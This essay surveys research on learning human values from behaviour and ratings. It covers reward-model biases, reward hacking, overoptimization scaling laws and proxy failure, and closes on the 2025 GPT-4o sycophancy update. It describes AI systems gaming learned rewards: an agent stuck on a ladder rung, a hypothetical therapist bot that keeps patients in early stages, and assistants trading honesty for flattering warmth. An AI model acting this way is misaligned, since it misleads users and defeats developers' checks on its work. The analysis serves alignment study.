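Suppose Dan writes about science for a newspaper and praises every well-presented study, including one with invented data. He may want to praise work that deserves it and mistake good presentation for merit. Or he may just like good presentation and be an excellent judge of it. Both explanations fit everything he has written, but he would want an assistant to warn him about invented data only if the first is correct.

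Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is very general. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

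When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and found that it doesn't solve the problem. In Dan's case, the simplest explanations would include these:

- He wants nothing, and writes what he writes by a fixed routine.
- At each moment he wants to do exactly what he does.
- At each moment he wants to do anything except what he does, and always picks the worst option.

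Each explanation is only slightly longer than a description of Dan's behaviour. A believable account of him would be longer still, because it would have to include how strongly each of his biases affects him in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and don't prove it. We also can't use simplicity to tell a reward function from its negative. If a planner and a reward function fit Dan's behaviour, then so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that tries to get as little reward as possible, and this pair is about as simple.

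Watching Dan for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. If someone told him that the data were invented and he withdrew his praise, most people would conclude that he had cared about merit all along. But they would be assuming that people usually choose better when they know more, and an observer who didn't assume this could conclude that the news had clouded his judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes.

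Learning is still possible if the learner starts with suitable assumptions. De Font-Reaulx describes a Bayesian approach, which combines behaviour with prior information about a person's beliefs and desires. In his example, a shopper takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the learner is initially 99 percent sure that he wants tuna rather than anchovies, and knows that shoppers take the wrong can 5 percent of the time, the chance that he took the anchovies by mistake is 84 percent. Similarly, if Dan has often written angrily about fraud, a learner has reason to treat his praise for the invented data as a mistake.

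Reward models for chatbots rely on a strong assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry formula, which implies that people usually pick the better answer and make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which parts of the reward comparisons leave undetermined, even if the formula is exactly right and the data are unlimited. Comparisons between whole histories can't rule out *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to each state. Over a whole history the added terms cancel, apart from a constant, so shaping changes when the reward arrives but not which policy is best.

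Comparisons also don't determine the reward for anything that can't happen in the training environment, which is a more serious problem for complex values. The formula −a + 2am, with *a* for admiration and *m* for merit, gave the right score in all four cases. But if nobody in the training environment ever admired a fraud, two other formulas would fit the data just as well.

| Case | a | am | −a + 2am |
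|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery, ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discovery, admired | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud, admired (never seen in training) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The three formulas agree on every comparison that anyone could collect in this environment, but the first gives unmerited admiration positive value, the second gives it zero value, and the third gives it negative value. Skalse and colleagues note that when a system reaches states very different from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

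### How much something is valued, and why

The utility functions that many researchers use to represent what people want lack a different kind of information. A utility function can record how much Miriam values being vaccinated and how much she values avoiding the flu, but, as de Font-Reaulx points out, it can't record that she values the vaccination *because* it helps her avoid the flu.

De Font-Reaulx's causal links between outcomes would supply the reason for a choice, and a learner could follow them in both directions. If it saw Miriam get a flu shot, it could infer that she wants to avoid the flu. He thinks this is good news for the safety of advanced AI. Nobody has shown by their behaviour what they think of a catastrophe that has never happened, but a learner could infer that people want to avoid it because it would destroy things they care about.

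His formula, V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ), works for the vaccination but fails for merited admiration. Let *o* be a scientist's being admired and *x* her work's having merit. Suppose that merit is worth 5 to her and that her work has a 90 percent chance of having it. Being admired doesn't change that chance, so

Impact(o, x) = (0.9 × 5) − (0.9 × 5) = 0

The full version of the formula counts only what an outcome would cause, so it excludes any *evidence* of merit that admiration may provide. The remaining term is r(o), the worth of being admired in itself, which is the same whether she made a discovery or committed a fraud.

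To fix this, r has to depend on *x* as well as on *o*. If being admired is worth 1 in itself when the work has merit and −1 when it doesn't, and *q* is the probability of merit, then

V(o) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ) = 2q − 1 + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

With *q* at 0.9, being admired is worth 0.8 to her, plus the value of whatever it leads to, such as research grants.

This makes learning harder because, for each thing people value for its own sake, the learner must also find out which other facts its value depends on. If ten yes-or-no facts might matter, it may have to learn 1,024 values, one for each combination, instead of a single value. De Font-Reaulx could keep his original formula by including merit in the description of the outcome, as Moore's followers do, but the learner would still have to find the right description among a vast number of possible ones.

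The revised formula keeps much of the proposal's appeal. Given that Ana values Ben's friendship and that friendship requires real goodwill, a learner can predict that she wouldn't want anyone to pay him to visit her, even if nobody has ever suggested it. The learner would infer this from what friendship consists of rather than from its effects.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. Similarly, a scientist who doesn't know that a colleague invented the data may be certain that the work has merit. Admiring it is worth 1 by her own estimate, but −1 given the true facts. A system that learns from her choices will learn her estimate unless it also models what she doesn't know.

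### Means treated as ends

If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical result about how much harm can come from confusing the two reasons.

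In one example, an agent moves between three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes the agent to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the final goal, which has a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore maximizes the learned reward by staying there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

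Marklund and colleagues proved that in this example, even a slight tendency to reward states for what they lead to has the same effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They also explain why learned rewards may have this tendency. When people choose between two clips of an agent's behaviour, they consider where each clip seems to be heading, but a common learning method assumes that they count only the rewards within the clip. If people choose this way and each clip shows a single step, the method recovers their value function instead of their reward function, given enough data.

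The proof of severe misalignment applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of this confusion is probably too strict for most real settings. But they discuss a similar result from an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients first practise resisting a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. A system rewarded for each short success could keep repeating the first stage, especially since a cured patient would stop coming.

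Similarly, people put up with awkward first meetings because they hope to make friends, and a system that learned from their choices might keep arranging first meetings. This mistake about instrumental dependence could clearly be corrected by scoring a first meeting only for what it is worth in itself and scoring the friendship separately. This correction would not work for admiration, because no single score is right for both merited and unmerited admiration.

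### Approval that may not be merited

Raters can judge only what they see. Someone comparing two chatbot answers can read both and perhaps check a few claims, but usually can't repeat an experiment or find out who did the work. If two conversations are the same word for word but only one speaker means well, neither a rater nor a reward model can distinguish them using only the transcripts.

A rater's approval, like the admiration it is supposed to measure, is an attitude that can be merited or unmerited. A rater may approve of an answer because it deserves approval, or because it sounds confident or agrees with the rater's opinions. A reward model trained on approval learns to predict approval whether or not the answer deserved it.

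The problem gets worse if fewer of the answers that people admire deserve admiration. Suppose 90 percent of the admired answers in the training data deserve it, and deserved admiration scores 1 while undeserved admiration scores −1. A reward model that can't tell the two apart can at best give every admired answer the average score, 0.8.

Developers then train a policy to produce answers that score well. Suppose only 10 percent of the new policy's admired answers deserve admiration. The average true worth of admiration is now 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, but the learned reward for each admired answer is still 0.8, because people admire the new answers as much as the old. If the policy used to win admiration for 50 answers in every 100 and now wins it for all 100, the total learned reward rises from 40 to 80, while the true total falls from 40 to −80.

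The fall from 90 to 10 percent is invented, but smaller changes matter too. If 60 percent of the admired answers deserve admiration, admiration is worth 0.2, a quarter of the learned reward. New ratings won't reveal the change if the raters can't recognise undeserving answers, but a careful check of a small sample might. If experts examined 50 of the new answers and found that 45 didn't deserve admiration, the developers would know that something had gone wrong.

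The example illustrates a theorem about using a learned reward in a new environment. Some kinds of data, such as records of what an expert does, reveal at most the average reward that follows each action. When 90 percent of admired answers deserve admiration, scoring them all 0.8 gives the same average as scoring the deserving ones 1 and the others −1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of the results change in a new environment, a reward that fits the old averages could have any average there. Comparisons between particular results provide more information only if raters can tell a deserved success from an undeserved one.

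### Do language models already have the concept of merit?

Optimists can reply that a reward model doesn't have to learn about merit from the ratings alone. Developers usually build reward models from language models, whose training data include many discussions of who deserves credit for what. If such a model has already learned the concept of merit, training on the ratings only has to connect reward to that concept. The reward model might then give a bad answer a low score even when the answer would have fooled the raters.

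This reply gets some support from the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many kinds of mind, including human minds and the AI systems people are likely to build, will use roughly the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". An online essay, *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, accepts this for many concepts but suggests that kindness and helpfulness may be less natural for an AI than they seem to people.

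The essay also explains why having the right concept may not be enough. It describes a hypothetical chatbot with a component that learns from scratch to predict human ratings, using the chatbot's own beliefs as inputs. This component could learn to favour answers that match what the chatbot believes, which would amount to valuing honesty, or answers that match what the chatbot expects the *user* to believe. The two rules are about equally simple, since each requires one comparison, but the rule about the user's beliefs predicts ratings better because it also predicts the raters' mistakes. The essay concedes that current chatbots don't work like this, and that starting from human text probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

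How much this objection matters depends on whether raters' mistakes are predictable. Suppose people choose the more deserving answer in 950 of 1,000 comparisons. If the 50 mistakes are random, no rule can predict them, and a reward model does best by giving the more deserving answer a 95 percent chance each time. The training penalty, −log P, then averages about 0.2. But if people make mistakes whenever the worse answer is much longer, and only then, a rule that considers both merit and length can predict all 1,000 choices and bring the penalty close to 0. Training will favour that rule even if the model has a good concept of merit.

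In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen discusses a more basic doubt about whether a machine can learn a final value at all. Learning means correcting something against a standard. If a machine corrects its goals against a standard, then meeting that standard seems to be its real goal, and the corrected goals are only means to it. By this argument, a machine trained on approval could learn that merit is a good way to win approval, but could not learn to value merit for its own sake.

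Petersen answers that a machine can start with a vague final goal and learn what it involves, much as people do with happiness. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's goal is to realize whatever values someone has described in an envelope. The machine can revise its beliefs about what is in the envelope without changing its goal. Such a machine could treat ratings as evidence about what people value and discount any it had reason to think were mistaken. The usual training for a reward model doesn't allow for this, because the model is trained only to predict the ratings.

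Petersen also suggests combining several simple rewards that track the same thing. A machine rewarded only for seeing paperclips could tape a photograph of paperclips to its camera. Fooling itself would be harder if its reward also depended on the feel of the wire and the sound of the clips landing in a pile. Similarly, a system that learns about scientific merit could use praise, a successful replication and an expert's check of the data. If each missed a fraud 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would miss it 0.8 percent of the time. They would offer much less protection if the same trick could fool all of them.

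### What do reward models respond to?

If reward models had learned to recognise merit, they would score a better answer higher even when a worse one had a more impressive style. The benchmark RM-Bench tests this with three kinds of answer pairs. The better answer has the more impressive style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more impressive style in hard pairs. According to *SteerRM* (2026), RM-Bench showed that many reward models do little better than chance on the hard pairs.

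*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the percentage of correct choices for one reward model and for two attempts to reduce its bias:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| With the proposed method | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 |
| With a correction for length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 |

The original model got 70 percent right when the styles matched, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so it could recognise quality to some extent. On the hard pairs, it did worse than guessing. The proposed method raised accuracy on those pairs but lowered it slightly more on the easy ones. The correction for length, which the experimenters tried only once, went too far, and the model did worse than guessing when the better answer had the more impressive style. Neither method improved accuracy when the styles matched, so they seem to have changed how much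 style mattered without making the model better at recognising quality.

Other tests have found smaller effects. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with answer length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined whether reward models favour or penalise text that sounds like particular language models. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Correlations of that size account for roughly 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers.

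Some questions need a longer answer, so preferring one isn't always a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two ways of removing the preference for length made reward models less accurate overall. It mainly argues that correcting one bias can push training towards others, and that correcting for length is most likely to strengthen the rewards for flattery and for sounding confident. It also cites a finding that whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of whether people prefer it. Such a predictable mistake would lead a reward model away from merit, even if the model had the concept of merit.

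*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths. With an added penalty in training, length no longer affected the models' scores, and staying on topic affected them more. Developers can therefore reduce at least one surface bias, although a fraudulent paper can also stay on topic.

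Benchmark scores may also make reward models look better than they are. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, another test of reward models, for surface features that predict which answers count as correct. In the mathematics questions, answers with a teacherly opening were more likely to be preferred, and in the questions about facts, headings also helped predict the preferred answers. Only the questions about following precise instructions had no significant predictors among the 95 features tested. A reward model could therefore do well on parts of the benchmark without judging the content. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, finds the same weakness in automatic metrics for evaluating text, but shows that some of these metrics beat reward models on particular tasks.

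These tests mostly concern qualities that benchmark builders can establish in advance, such as whether a calculation is correct. A more direct test of the optimistic reply would be to train a reward model on ratings from people who can't recognise a certain kind of fault, then check whether the model still gives lower scores to answers with that fault. Experts could build such a test for scientific merit by planting errors that ordinary raters would miss. A test for friendship would be harder to build, because the fault might be insincere goodwill, which may leave no trace in the text.

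## What does optimizing a proxy do to a value with several necessary parts?

A reward model that can't tell real goodwill from fake may still rank most ordinary answers sensibly, because people who sound friendly usually mean well. But developers train a policy to produce the answers the model scores highest, and their friendliness may have little to do with goodwill. How much worse this makes the answers depends on how the parts of the value combine.

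### Warmth without honesty

Suppose an assistant can divide up to ten units of effort between warmth, *w*, which users can see, and honesty, *h*, which they can't. The proxy rewards only *w*. At first the assistant puts two units into each and leaves six unused. Training raises *w*, first by using the six spare units and then by taking effort from honesty.

| Warmth, honesty | Proxy: w | Value if w + h | Value if w × h | Value if w + h + wh |
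|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 (start) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8, 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 10, 0 (highest proxy) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5, 5 (even split) | 5 | 10 | 25 | 35 |

If value is w + h, maximizing the proxy loses nothing, because a unit of effort adds the same value whichever part it goes to. If value is w × h, it rises from 4 to 16 and then falls to 0, although an even split would have produced 25. It falls to 0 because both parts are necessary, so no amount of warmth makes up for a complete lack of honesty. The last column gives each part some value of its own, as Hurka's "moderate" views do. There, the assistant ends slightly better than it began, but far below the 26 it reached on the way.

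Early tests of this proxy would be reassuring, because warmth and value rise together in all three columns between (2, 2) and (8, 2). Value then begins to fall while warmth keeps rising, and a developer who can see only warmth has no sign of the fall.

### The missing attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about proxies that leave something out. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes that people care about, and a robot changes the state. They make four main assumptions:

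- People always want more of each attribute, whatever the levels of the others.
- Resources are scarce, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another.
- The robot's proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of them.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

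That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set.) Then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually reduces people's utility to that level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any optimization method the robot uses.

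A formula with invented numbers shows why the loss has no limit. Let utility be −e^(−w) − e^(−h), where w is warmth, h is honesty, and negative h means active deception. Let w + h be at most 10. Each extra unit of warmth adds less utility than the one before, while each further unit of honesty lost lowers utility by more. Utility is about −0.01 at (w, h) = (5, 5), −1 at (10, 0), −148 at (15, −5) and −22,000 at (20, −10).

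Warmth and honesty contribute separately to this utility, so unlimited loss doesn't require one value to depend on another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that separate contributions are enough for unlimited loss if, among other conditions, the benefit of spending more on any one attribute shrinks towards zero. When one value does depend on another, total loss can happen under milder conditions. In the w × h column, effort moves between warmth and honesty at a constant rate and honesty never drops below zero, yet the utility still falls to zero.

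Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, about 30 percent below the best. If utility were the product of the attributes instead, the best state would be worth 625 and the final one 0.

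The theorem assumes that people always want more of each attribute, so it does not cover unmerited admiration. Admiration for a fraud has negative value, so a system that increases it does harm even when resources are plentiful. This is why total value fell in the earlier example as admiration spread to less deserving answers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. With honesty held at 2, the assistant would stop at (8, 2), where the value is 16. This is safe but short of 25.

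The designer's other option is to update the proxy. At (8, 2), another unit of warmth would add 2 to w × h and another unit of honesty would add 8, so the designer should now reward honesty. As effort shifts from warmth back to honesty, value rises to 21, 24 and then 25, where the designer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep improving the outcome if the robot doesn't waste resources and people intervene often enough relative to how fast it changes the world. If the robot can waste resources, the safest plan in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

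Both remedies require information that the warmth proxy lacks. The person in their model sees the whole state before choosing each new proxy, whereas the assistant's users can't see *h*. Updating the proxy would help only if someone could measure honesty, perhaps by having experts audit a sample of answers.

Designers could also stop maximizing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, recalls the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that reaching a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. If the assistant had to keep both warmth and honesty at 4 or more, w × h would be at least 16. Someone would still have to measure honesty, and Heylighen doubts that anyone could list all the variables that matter in a realistic decision.

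### When could a higher score mean a worse outcome?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if one policy can score higher on it than another but have lower true reward. The warmth proxy is hackable when value is w × h, because moving from (w, h) = (8, 2) to (9, 1) raises the proxy but lowers the value from 16 to 9.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less (1 versus 2).

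The example changes if the rooms have value only together, say because guests are coming and the visit will succeed only if all three rooms are clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is still unhackable, meaning that a higher score never comes with a worse outcome, because no plan scores higher than cleaning everything. But a robot that skips the kitchen gets the same top score and achieves nothing.

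The proxy loses even this limited safety and becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans the attic and the bedroom, its proxy score is 2 and the true value is 0. If it tosses a coin and cleans either all three rooms or none, the average score is 1 and the average value is 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly all proxies are hackable, meaning that a policy can score higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. When a robot can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The same is true if the robot considers only policies that come close to the highest proxy score. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, useful unhackable proxies exist.

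They acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, because a single pair of badly ranked policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find them. A hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. They advise developers to use learned rewards in a controlled setting and to validate the resulting policy before deploying it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and it counts as hackable only if maximizing it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy did. By this standard, the warmth proxy is hackable if value is w × h, which falls from 4 to 0, but not if value is w + h + wh, which starts at 8 and ends at 10, even though it has fallen by 16 from its peak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy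 can meet this standard.

### Over-optimization curves

These definitions don't establish how soon a learned reward starts to mislead. Measuring this with people would require a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

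They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n* sampling, has the language model write *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. They measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, d = √KL. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(A − B·log d)

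A and B are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. With A = 1 and B = 0.25, the best-of-n curve would rise to a gain of 1 at d = 2 and return to 0 at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of B, so their gold scores fell more slowly.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because training produced answers unlike those the small models had learned from. A model might learn that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They compare this failure with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case of a proxy that omits a relevant attribute. Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with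 higher proxy scores would still raise the average gold score. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the average gold score would rise half as much as the average proxy score.

They also tested the usual KL penalty. It made training stop earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They calculated that collecting fresh labels should help more. If developers train a new reward model for each of *k* equal stages, the final gold score should rise by B·d·log k, assuming A and B stay constant.

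*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

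√min(log M, K)

Developers should therefore let K grow about as fast as log M. A tighter limit gives up some of the improvement the data could support, and a looser one risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a linear function of M. The pattern persisted when random errors changed about a third of the labels. But log M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

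If the rule is right, more data brings small returns. If it is an exact proportion, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues also describe a more pessimistic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They model an agent choosing among a very large number of outcomes and find that the outcome is catastrophic with high probability.

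These experiments probably understate the problem for values with hidden parts. The gold model scores the same text as the proxies, so the curves measure how far their scores diverge. If neither model can detect whether the goodwill in an answer is sincere, a loss of sincerity won't appear in either score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

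### When is a penalty on divergence enough?

A reward model can be very accurate on average and still cause a large loss. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers from the original model are worth 5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one is a warm lie that is worth 0 but scores 10. The average error is only 0.01, yet a policy that maximizes the score will tell the lie every time, so all its answers will be worth 0.

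A strong enough KL penalty can prevent this, because a policy that always tells the lie is far from a model that tells it once in 1,000 answers. With the penalized reward described at the start, E[r] − β·KL, the best policy tells the lie in about 1 percent of its answers if β is 2, 13 percent if β is 1, and 96 percent if β is 0.5.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes when such a penalty works in general. It treats the learned reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the value and *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, then weakening the penalty raises the value without limit, provided that the value itself has no upper limit. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward even though they barely differ from the original model and are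 no more useful.

Invented figures show how this is possible. Suppose one in a billion of the original model's answers mistakenly gets a score of 1,000. A policy that raises that rate to one in 1,000 increases its average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 from the original model. If instead one in 10¹⁸ answers mistakenly gets a score of a million, raising that rate to one in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00003. The larger the error the policy exploits, the less it has to diverge from the original model to get the same gain.

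Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see whether this happens in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strange inputs that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while producing a divergence of more than 13. They didn't search all possible inputs, so more extreme errors may exist.

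Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, which is puzzling if errors are usually light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors weren't independent of the value. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. The answers with very high scores are then mostly mediocre ones that the reward model has greatly overrated.

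The warmth proxy also breaks the independence condition. If value is w × h, the proxy is 8 below the value at (8, 2) and 10 above it at (10, 0), so it starts to overrate the assistant as honesty approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the failure that heavy tails can cause, although imposing a bound can have unintended effects. A bound wouldn't help here because warmth is already capped at 10. A penalty could still keep the assistant near (8, 2), but choosing its strength would require knowing roughly where value starts to fall.

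### When people adopt the proxy

People also pursue measures at the expense of what those measures are meant to track. In Heylighen's example, judging scientists by how many papers they publish encourages them to split one solid result into several fragments. A scientist may do this reluctantly, to keep a job, and still care most about understanding. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in people who no longer feel reluctant.

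*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a relative of Nguyen's who planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the opera or dinners.

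Nguyen calls this *value capture*. It happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning. His other examples include grade averages, citation rates and likes on social media. He thinks people are vulnerable because clear, simple measures are easier to use, both in thinking privately and in justifying themselves to others. For example, a person can defend a walk by pointing to 10,000 steps more easily than they can explain what an evening with a friend was worth.

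On this definition, a person can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone who counts steps as a reminder to exercise, and forgets about them when a friend suggests the opera, still judges the count by its purpose. Nguyen argues that working out what one values, and adjusting it in the light of experience, is a central part of governing one's own life. In value capture, people hand this work over and take their values "off the rack". The measures they adopt often suit someone else, such as large institutions with an interest in bureaucratic management (Ohio State University, *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*).

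A captured person and an over-optimized policy can behave the same way for different reasons. Training never rewarded honesty in the assistant that ends at (10, 0), so the assistant hasn't abandoned it. John and Shelley presumably did value their friend's company, and they could see that they were missing dinner with her, so a better measuring device wouldn't necessarily have helped them. They might have recovered if someone had reminded them why they came.

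The two failures also differ in who can notice them. When a policy goes wrong, its developers may still care about honesty and can find the error by using their own judgment as the standard. Value capture changes that standard. If the people who judge the assistant came to think friendliness was only warmth, they would rate the friendliness of (10, 0) as ten out of ten, and an audit based on their opinions would find nothing wrong.

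## What happens when chatbots are trained on signs of approval and attachment?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model similar to the invented assistant that gave up honesty for warmth. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, meaning that a model agrees with users or praises them more than the facts justify. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

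### User ratings in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, which reflect things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

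Changing the weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 3 and a flattering one 2, while user ratings give them 1 and 4. If user ratings have 10 percent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 2.8 to 2.2. If they have 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by the same margin. (The figures are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't include its weights.)

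OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on users' approval, which the new reward also used. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is qualitative.

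If a chatbot praises a user's foolish business plan, it gives the sign of merited admiration, but the first condition for merited admiration isn't met because the plan isn't good. The user may then give the answer a thumbs-up, which is also unmerited approval, since the answer wasn't good either. Training on that rating rewards the chatbot for the praise.

This is evidence that reward contributed to the sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI didn't report comparing models that differed only in whether they were trained with the user ratings.

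### How often do chatbots affirm users?

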